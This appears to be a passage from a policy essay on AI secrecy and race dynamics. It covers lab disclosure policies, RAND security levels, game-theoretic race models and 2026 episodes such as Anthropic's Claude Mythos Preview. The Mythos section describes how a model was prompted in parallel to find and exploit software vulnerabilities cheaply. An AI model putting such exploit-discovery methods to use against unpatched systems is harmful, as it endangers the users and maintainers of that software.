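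Under Conjecture's policy, any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. One person, the "infohazard coordinator", knows about every secret and private project and can veto new members. The first was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive. The company promised to fire anyone who broke the rules on purpose, including senior leaders. When it worked with other organizations, it relied mainly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished".

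These rules resemble compartments and need-to-know restrictions, but they exclude people for different reasons. An official using the clearance guidelines would worry about a researcher's foreign relatives, while a project leader at Conjecture would worry about whom the researcher talks to and whether they might train a faster network. The policy covered the company's friends and collaborators, and Conjecture said it aimed to prevent leaks, particularly accidental ones, and was not trying to resist spies.

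Conjecture also made it difficult to reverse a decision to keep something secret. Every member of a secret project and the coordinator had to agree before it could become private. Every member of a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree before it could become public. These rules protect against the unilateralist's curse, because one optimist can't release the information alone, but they also let the most pessimistic member block a release. If ten people independently judge a harmless safety result, and each has a 90 percent chance of correctly approving its release, all ten will approve it only 35 percent of the time.

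Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, but it has published little about how the rules worked in practice. In 2023 it turned to cognitive emulation, a research program to build AI whose reasoning people could follow and whose abilities they could limit. Leahy later campaigned for governments to stop the race to build AI that surpasses people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had adopted a simpler rule in November 2018, when Nate Soares, who then ran it, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares wanted researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first worrying that it might help someone build dangerous AI. The rule also spared them the work of explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders.

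In December 2020, Soares wrote that the main research program behind this secrecy had largely failed. In January 2024, MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Scher and colleagues at MIRI later drafted the treaty. Withholding MIRI's results could not slow larger laboratories that were making progress without them.

Anthropic took a more flexible approach. It generally did not publish its work on capabilities, and it decided on other papers case by case, weighing the benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI. Difficult cases went through a formal review. Anthropic has since published a great deal of safety research but disclosed much less about how it trains its models.

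Anthropic has also used what it knows to build stronger models. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that the top version beat competing models on most common tests. This is consistent with its publication policy, which kept its methods from other developers but did not limit its own use of them. Whether the policy slowed the field depends on whether withholding the work held those developers back more than Anthropic's products pushed them to move faster.

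Safety researchers disagree about how much such rules can achieve. Some have argued that nearly all ideas about AI should be shared only in private, with trusted colleagues. They think far more people are trying to make AI capable than to make it safe, so a finding that helps both groups does more harm than good. Others reply that useful ideas are much rarer than this suggests. They say that busy laboratories ignore most proposals, and that knowing which idea works is often more valuable than the idea itself. They also think that researchers who are afraid to discuss AI will understand it less well and do worse safety work.

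The critics also raise the problem of deciding who counts as trusted. Many people at leading AI companies sincerely believe they are making AI safer. A safety researcher who excludes them needs some standard other than agreement with the researcher's own views.

### RAND's five security levels

The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is much closer to weapons secrecy. They asked 20 specialists in AI and security, including at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, how attackers might obtain algorithmic insights and which protections would work. They used the answers to develop five security levels, each designed to stop an attacker with more people, time and money than the last.

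The levels are cumulative. Compartments become stricter at each one, as the table shows.

| Level | Attacker | Sharing inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Any employee with a valid login can read internal documents |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million; also disloyal employees | Each compartment has a codeword, a list of approved people and its own nondisclosure agreement |
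| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people must approve access to the most sensitive insights |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and the full support of a leading state | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, in separate secure buildings |

To show how compartments work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company with a training recipe that greatly reduces the computing power it needs. Dr. Chen, a researcher who chooses training data, wants to know how the recipe performs with different data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At level two, the recipe's team leader gives her a summary that answers her question. At level three, software logs the transfer and raises an alert because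 the two compartments have never exchanged information.

By level five, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. She sends her request through administrators who can't see technical content. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a storage device under a two-person rule. Someone who steals everything in Dr. Chen's compartment gets the summary but not the recipe.

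The specialists agreed that compartments were essential and ranked human sources as the most serious threat. They disagreed about the more expensive measures. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought that facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping were necessary to stop a hostile state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Companies could probably adopt the first three levels without fundamentally changing how they work. Levels four and five would restrict travel and remote work, and staff at level five might have to live on site.

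A friendly competitor does not fit neatly on this scale. A company that pays people to steal secrets belongs at level three, industrial espionage, but one that learns a method through a joint project or government briefing needs no money or skill to obtain it. That company may still be the recipient most likely to use the method to build stronger AI.

Level five also restricts access by nationality. A company would share particular insights only with people cleared by a single country, and would not routinely share them with foreign governments or foreign staff. An American company under this rule would exclude a British safety researcher but could admit a cleared American who wanted to build as fast as possible.

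### Protections that depend on an enemy

Many of these protections work the same way against a friendly rival as against a foreign intelligence service. They include encryption, access lists, careful disposal of old devices, and checks on papers and talks before staff give them in public. At level four, developers who handle sensitive insights may not use AI coding assistants that send data to another company. That rule could matter more against rivals than against spies, since some companies that sell these assistants also build competing models. Also at level four, the company gives each group a slightly different version of a sensitive document so that it can trace a leak, whoever received it.

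Other measures make sense mainly against spies. These include shielding rooms against electronic eavesdropping, restricting travel to high-risk countries, checking hardware for tampering during delivery, and asking staff to report relationships that someone could use to coerce them. A company that wanted only to keep its methods from law-abiding rivals could skip most of these and save its researchers a good deal of trouble.

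Some protections work better against people in the same field than against adversaries. A nondisclosure agreement may deter an employee who plans to stay in the industry, but it does little to deter an agent who plans to leave the country. Conjecture's threat to a leaker's reputation works only on people who care what other safety researchers think of them.

The two sets of rules also differ on conversation. Conjecture told staff to share secret and private information aloud by default and to avoid writing it down, because documents and messages spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard casual conversation as a major risk, since some of the most valuable insights take only a few minutes to explain. At level five, staff could discuss protected insights only inside approved secure areas. Speaking aloud leaves fewer copies to find later, but it makes a leak harder to trace because there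 is no record of who learned what.

Compartments do offer some protection against use, because an engineer who knows one part of a training method cannot rebuild all of it at another company. Fewer people can therefore act on their own. Compartments also slow the company's own research. Dr. Chen waits longer for her answer at level five than she would with a chat message, and she may miss something she would have seen in the full recipe. A security team sees this delay as a drawback, but someone worried about acceleration might welcome it.

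However, the people who run the company still need to see how the parts fit together. Conjecture's coordinator knew every secret for this reason. A chief executive with a complete picture of the work can order everyone to build, and no compartment inside the company would prevent it.

Someone screening for that risk would have to ask different questions from those in a clearance investigation, such as how many chips a developer owns, what it has promised investors, and whether it would agree not to train models with the method. A university group with a few dozen chips might pass even if some of its members had relatives abroad, while a highly trusted defense contractor might fail. The answers would also go out of date quickly. A laboratory with no plans to build a larger model this year may decide to build one after raising money or falling behind a competitor, and by then it would already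 know the method.

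## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

A laboratory reacts to falling behind only if it learns it is behind, and it can learn that without finding out how its competitor got ahead.

A progress signal shows outsiders how far a developer has come but not how it got there. It could be a benchmark score, a product launch, a large chip order or a rumor. Governments classify information mainly to protect methods, because an enemy needs the method to copy a weapon. They also hide their positions, such as the size of a stockpile, usually so that an enemy can't plan around them. In a race between AI developers, a progress signal could by itself lead a competitor to work faster or skip tests, or it could reassure the competitor that it has time to be careful. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when each effect is stronger.

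### A race with three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of building a successful AI rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

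A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner when μ is 10, but often does when μ is 0.5.

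Armstrong and colleagues compared a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, one in which each team knows only its own, and one in which everybody knows every team's. They thought the first case was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect a value of *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

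*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. If it took any more precautions, the follower would reduce its own and win.

Suppose the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. The leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. If the gap in capability were only 0.05, the leader's safety level would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster 90 percent.

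When neither team knows either team's capability, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins. Both choose a safety level of μ/(2*e*), again up to a maximum of 1. When both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level depends on the gap between them, which averages μ/3 for two random numbers between 0 and μ. If μ is no larger than *e*, the winner's average safety level is μ/(3*e*), a third lower than when the teams know neither capability.

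Information raises the risk here because it makes close races more intense. A team without it can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would make it the winner, and usually it would not. When two teams know they are close, the follower can see that a small cut would be enough to win, so the leader has to cut first. A team that knows it has a wide lead can be careful and still win, but this doesn't offset the added risk, because wide gaps are less common than narrow ones and a wider lead can't make a team safer once it is completely safe.

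The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row, but no real developer can choose it. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on the row. In the bottom row, sharing information makes the race safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if that capability is low. When μ is small, every team's capability is low, so even the winner will have taken big risks. If the teams knew each other's capabilities, one with a large lead could take fewer risks.

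More competitors raise the chance of disaster when every team knows the others' progress. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, that chance is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than the teams in a two-team race.

Each team in this model chooses its safety level once, and no team can respond to a rival's restraint. The model also has no dates, so it can't show whether information makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The only part of acceleration it covers is teams cutting safety work to win.

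### Enemies and friendly competitors

The chance of disaster depends heavily on the enmity term. With a known gap of 0.2, it is 80 percent at an enmity of 1 and 60 percent at 0.5. It falls to zero at an enmity of 0.2 or below, because the follower would rather let the leader win safely than win dangerously itself.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more when enmity and capability are both low, and keep their knowledge private when either is high. They define enmity as how much a team minds losing to a rival, whatever the rival's nationality or intentions, so their finding doesn't necessarily support the weapons model, in which officials tell allies what they hide from enemies. Two American companies that would each go bankrupt if the other won could have higher enmity than an American company and a British government laboratory. In that case, officials who used nationality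 to decide whom to tell would share information with the wrong teams.

The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it can't represent a race in which a company has one bitter rival and three friendly ones. Armstrong and colleagues list building trust and sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. A company that hides its progress from a friendly competitor may therefore make that competitor less friendly.

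Ignorance of a rival's progress could also lead hostile states into war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each think they are stronger and go to war expecting to win. Better information would reduce that risk. But they also warn that a state may be quick to attack in a crisis if it fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and accurate information could confirm that fear.

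### Races that depend partly on luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most capable team always wins if safety levels are equal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They added a parameter for decisiveness, or how reliably greater capability leads to victory. When decisiveness is zero, every team has the same chance of winning whatever it does. As an example of a trailing team making an important discovery first, they cite Soviet scientists, who found that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor before Fermi used it but did not apply the finding to their own program.

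Teams have less reason to cut safety when luck helps decide who wins. Suppose two evenly matched teams both choose complete safety and have an enmity of 0.5. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected value of 0.75. If one team could guarantee victory by cutting its safety level to 0.8, its expected value would rise to 0.8. If the same cut raised its chance of winning only to 55 percent, its expected value would fall to about 0.67, so it would do better to stay completely safe even if it knew exactly how close its rival was.

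Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races with very low decisiveness are completely safe whatever the teams know. As decisiveness rises, races are at first most dangerous when each team knows only its own capability, because a team may wrongly believe that it is behind and start taking risks. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive. They tentatively conclude that developers should reveal their capabilities at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They add that leading AI laboratories have regularly published results on capabilities while investing heavily in safety, which is not what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

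They changed a second assumption so that a team that loses the race can also contribute to a disaster. Weaker teams then become more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. But each team also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, as a country does when it cuts carbon emissions, so it takes fewer of them. The second effect is stronger, so overall risk goes up.

A competitor's reaction to a progress signal also depends on whether it thinks it can catch up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) mainly studies warnings about dangerous capabilities, but this part of the argument applies to any signal. News of a lead makes early investment more valuable to a rival if the lead is open to challenge, but discourages investment if the lead is out of reach. Ding cites research on patent races in which firms announce breakthroughs to discourage rivals from investing.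 A developer who wanted to slow everyone might then do better to publicize a huge lead than to hide it, though a rival with enough money may never accept that a lead is out of reach.

### Watching for a rival to stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and then model two firms in that position.

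Each firm develops its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As the more advanced firm advances further, the risk grows of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Early on, the gain from continuing outweighs the risk, so neither firm wants to stop. Later, a firm would prefer to stop even if its rival had already stopped. This happens when further development would increase its profits at a lower rate than the rate at which disaster might strike.

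If each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, so it doesn't risk being left behind. If there is a very long delay before firms learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops could fall far behind in the meantime, so both may race until disaster is certain. Transparency therefore makes this race safer, whereas it usually made Armstrong and colleagues' race more dangerous, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is still advancing and can stop in response, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams learned how strong a rival was but could not respond to its later decisions.

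Transparency can still backfire if the firms only partly trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low, while rational firms almost certainly stop when it is high. In between, they may do either, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse. Each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and it has less to lose by waiting if that proof will come soon. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

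Trust plays part of the role here that enmity plays in the older model. Seeing a competitor's progress helps both sides if the competitor is friendly, meaning it would stop if others did, but better information doesn't help against a rival that will never stop.

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, while in the middle range either outcome can last. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but some racing outcomes survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

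The paper also covers firms that keep new models hidden until release. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and each firm sees the other's work six months late. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before the rival notices. A longer delay allows a bigger secret lead, which makes racing more tempting. Ding lists this paper and *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026), by Biais, Landier and Vives, among models in which limits on what competitors can observe affect how much risk they take.

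Secrecy about progress could therefore undermine the restraint that people worried about acceleration want. But in these models, openness helps only if firms would stop when they saw a rival stop. If AI companies still benefit from pressing ahead whatever their rivals do, seeing each other's progress won't slow them down.

### Experiments and war games

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants to compete in a simple race. Participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

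How safely people played did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, though the researchers had expected safer play at the higher risk. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The rival's choices mattered more. In the fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the researchers included.

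These patterns fit the fear that news of a rival's progress leads competitors to cut corners, but the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had failed. All the participants could also see what their opponents did, so a better test would hide the opponent's position from half of them and compare the two groups. Since the setback hurt only the person who took the risk, the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that would hurt everyone.

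War games offer richer situations but weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. An interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen in almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. They said companies usually ended up racing, and often told governments that safety was important while giving it a low priority internally. Teams stole model weights or algorithmic secrets in most games, and deception was common even when teams agreed to slow down.

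Several teams often reached very advanced AI at the same time. In other games, the players divided into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. A side would do that only if it knew or suspected it was losing, so this supports Rendall and colleagues' worry about visible shifts in power. But the facilitators were recalling games designed around a race, and nobody varied what the players knew about each other. The widespread spying does suggest that players who couldn't see a rival's progress usually tried to find out.

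### The Navier–Stokes rumor

In September 2026, a rumor about one group's mathematics led OpenAI to redirect a large amount of computing power within a day. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize problems.

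According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and they began work on all the remaining ones that day. An internal model, running as groups of cooperating agents, first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down.

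The rumor turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI contacted them after finishing its proof, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. They had instead solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, so OpenAI had been racing to match a result that didn't exist. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a competitor with poor information can likewise overestimate how far behind it is. An accurate announcement might have drawn a smaller response, though it could also have pointed OpenAI to the right method.

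People dispute whether only news of success reached OpenAI. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that rumors of the pair's method had reached the company too. According to Live Science, the pair had their Euler result on 15 August, and on 3 September Buckmaster heard that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same approach. That approach, adding a smooth outside force, was unusual, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was trying it. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that its Euler proof didn't use an outside force. It said it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presented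 the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

If OpenAI's account is right, a few words about someone else's success were enough to start a major effort, but if Buckmaster's is right, the same rumor gave a valuable hint about the method, because the word "forced" alone would have narrowed the search. Security rules that separate methods from progress would be hard to apply to such a short secret.

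It is hard to tell how much the rumor changed. OpenAI said it was also responding to the new model, which it had been training since 28 August and was already performing unusually well in mathematics. Without the rumor, it might have tried the same problems a week or a month later. Ding suggests comparing the date of a competitor's action with its existing schedule, but OpenAI has not published one. There is also no evidence that the company cut safety work. It said it kept the monitoring and isolation it uses for all evaluations of its most advanced models. The episode shows that a progress signal can change what a rival works on, but it doesn't show whether a signal would make the rival less careful.

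### Published loss curves

Two months later, OpenAI deliberately revealed a signal of its progress. Developers start building a language model by pretraining it, which means training it to predict a huge amount of text. The model's loss, or a related number called perplexity, measures how well it predicts new text. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better.

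On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published these measurements for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki admitted that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought it more urgent for the industry to agree on shared safety measures. In September, Amodei had called for developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies had supported the idea.

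The evaluation organization METR examined the data two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. A competitor who had assumed OpenAI was improving steadily would have had reason for alarm.

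The curve also contained some information about method. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took it as rare evidence from inside a leading company that improving pretraining still produces better models. A rival that had doubts about spending more on pretraining could draw the same conclusion without learning any of the company's techniques.

Others thought competitors had learned little. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) wrote that the jump mostly matched what people in the field already knew. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research came together in one model around March. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) nonetheless thanked the company for publishing at "a real cost to itself".

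The measurements are also of limited use for judging who is ahead, because OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase, which competitors don't have. Competitors can see how quickly OpenAI is improving but can't run the same test on their own models, so they don't learn the gap that matters in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said he was responding in kind and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as assistants. A competitor could therefore misjudge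 a company that had made most of its recent progress in that stage.

The first known response to OpenAI's disclosure was another disclosure, as advocates of transparency would hope. But the two companies' leaders had already spoken in favor of slowing down, so this exchange may not show how a hostile or less cautious developer would react. Decisions about large training runs also take months to become visible, so Anthropic could have sped up its next model the same week it published its curve, and outsiders would not yet know.

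The effect of such disclosures may depend on how predictable progress has become. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If companies can also forecast how much a given investment will reduce their loss, the race becomes more decisive, and public knowledge is most dangerous in highly decisive races. But if gw is right that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then even one of the richest developers can't reliably turn money into progress. A rival that saw such a company pull ahead would have less reason to think skipping a few tests would close the gap.

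## Warning defenders without speeding up competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic knew that competitors would study their loss curves. A developer can also reveal its progress when it is only trying to warn people about a danger. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its newest model can break into hospital computers. The people who maintain those computers need to know so they can fix them. But a competitor that reads the warning learns that a model this capable exists, and may hurry to build one.

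If the competitor is a hostile state, officials can follow the weapons model and brief only cleared defenders. That works less well if the competitor is an American company, because it may have cleared staff and may make much of the software that needs fixing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

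Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let defenders use the model before attackers had anything like it. The launch partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own AI models. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It had already briefed senior US officials, including some at the federal agencies for cybersecurity and AI testing, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

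Anthropic withheld the model and the details of almost every flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed. For some of these, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Readers can't reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, they can use the hash to check that it is the original. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

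They disclosed much more about how capable the model was. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in several hundred attempts. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that this skill at building complete attacks was a main reason for restricting access.

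Carlini and colleagues also described their search method. They gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment, asked it in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and had copies of it examine different files. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Defenders could use these details to plan their own searches, but competitors could learn from them too. The fact that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking was perhaps the most useful to a competitor. The model's skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which the other leading laboratories were also pursuing. A competitor could conclude that it would get similar abilities by continuing, or speeding up, work it had already begun.

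Some of the news had leaked by accident in late March, when security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files publicly accessible online, including a draft announcement and internal benchmark results. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic's publishing system made files public by default, and the company brought forward its official announcement because of the leak. Competitors may have had about two weeks to react before 7 April.

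### OpenAI's response

OpenAI was not among the launch partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. On 14 April, OpenAI expanded its own program for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. The company argued that it would not be "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and planned to rely on identity checks and other evidence of trust instead.

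OpenAI then released a stronger general model, GPT-5.5, in late April. On 7 May it began a limited preview of a security version, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule because, as with the Navier–Stokes rumor, they don't know what the schedule was before. OpenAI appears to have sped up, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described GPT-5.4-Cyber as "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". But Willison also noted that OpenAI had started its access program in February, two months earlier. By 14 April, OpenAI was already preparing for stronger models over the next few months, and it is unlikely to have trained GPT-5.5 from scratch in the roughly two weeks between Anthropic's announcement and GPT-5.5's release.

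Giving more defenders access is also different from racing. Ding counts a response as pursuit only if the rival pushes ahead on capabilities, for example by starting a training run early. Anthropic also published the model's scores, so any effect on OpenAI might have come from the scores rather than the warning.

### How a warning can speed up a rival

Ding modeled a warning that contains no capability scores to find out whether a warning alone could speed up a rival. In the model, a laboratory tests its AI system and finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability 20 percent of the time. It can then publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real, and defenders act on it.

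The laboratory also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has passed a technical milestone. The rival doesn't know this but can guess, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those without one.

The rival chooses between keeping to its schedule and speeding up. Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the sender is advanced, since the rival might capture a market that it would otherwise lose, and nothing if the sender is not. It costs 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real, because rushing then makes an accident more likely and the rival would suffer from it too. After a warning, the rival therefore gains from speeding up only if *m*, the probability that the sender is advanced, is high enough:

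10*m* − 3 − 3 > 0, which simplifies to *m* > 0.6.

This is the pursuit threshold. Without any news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule.

If laboratories had to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would put the probability at 0.7 and speed up every time. But in this model laboratories can choose whether to warn. When the rival speeds up, an advanced sender loses 3 and any other sender loses 1. Each sender gains *b* from warning, including its own benefit from better defenses and any outside reward. Verifying the finding and removing details that attackers could use takes effort valued at between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up after a share *x* of warnings, an advanced laboratory warns only when the value of this effort is below *b* − 3*x*, and any other laboratory only when it is below *b* − *x*.

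Suppose the return is 4. If the rival never sped up, every laboratory with a dangerous finding and a cost below 4 would warn. Advanced laboratories would then send 70 percent of the warnings, enough to make the rival want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would warn only if their cost was below 1, and other laboratories only if theirs was below 3. Advanced laboratories would then send only 44 percent of the warnings, too few to make speeding up worthwhile.

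The rival therefore speeds up after some warnings and not others, which economists call a mixed equilibrium. Its rate settles where the probability is exactly 0.6:

0.7(*b* − 3*x*) / [0.7(*b* − 3*x*) + 0.3(*b* − *x*)] = 0.6, which simplifies to *x* = *b*/6.6.

With a return of 4, the rival speeds up after 60.61 percent of warnings. Advanced laboratories report 18 percent of their dangerous findings, and others report 28 percent. Given the same evidence of danger, a laboratory with a cost of 3 would warn if it wasn't advanced but stay silent if it was. This is bad for defenders, who would probably get their earliest warnings from the most advanced laboratories.

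### Adding a confidential channel

Ding assumes that an accident would hurt both laboratories. Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, while a rival that speeds up raises that chance by 4 points. If the rival speeds up after 60.61 percent of warnings, the average warning lowers the chance by about 0.6 points. Most laboratories never send a warning, so the overall chance of an accident falls by only 0.0244 points, from a starting level of 3.6 percent.

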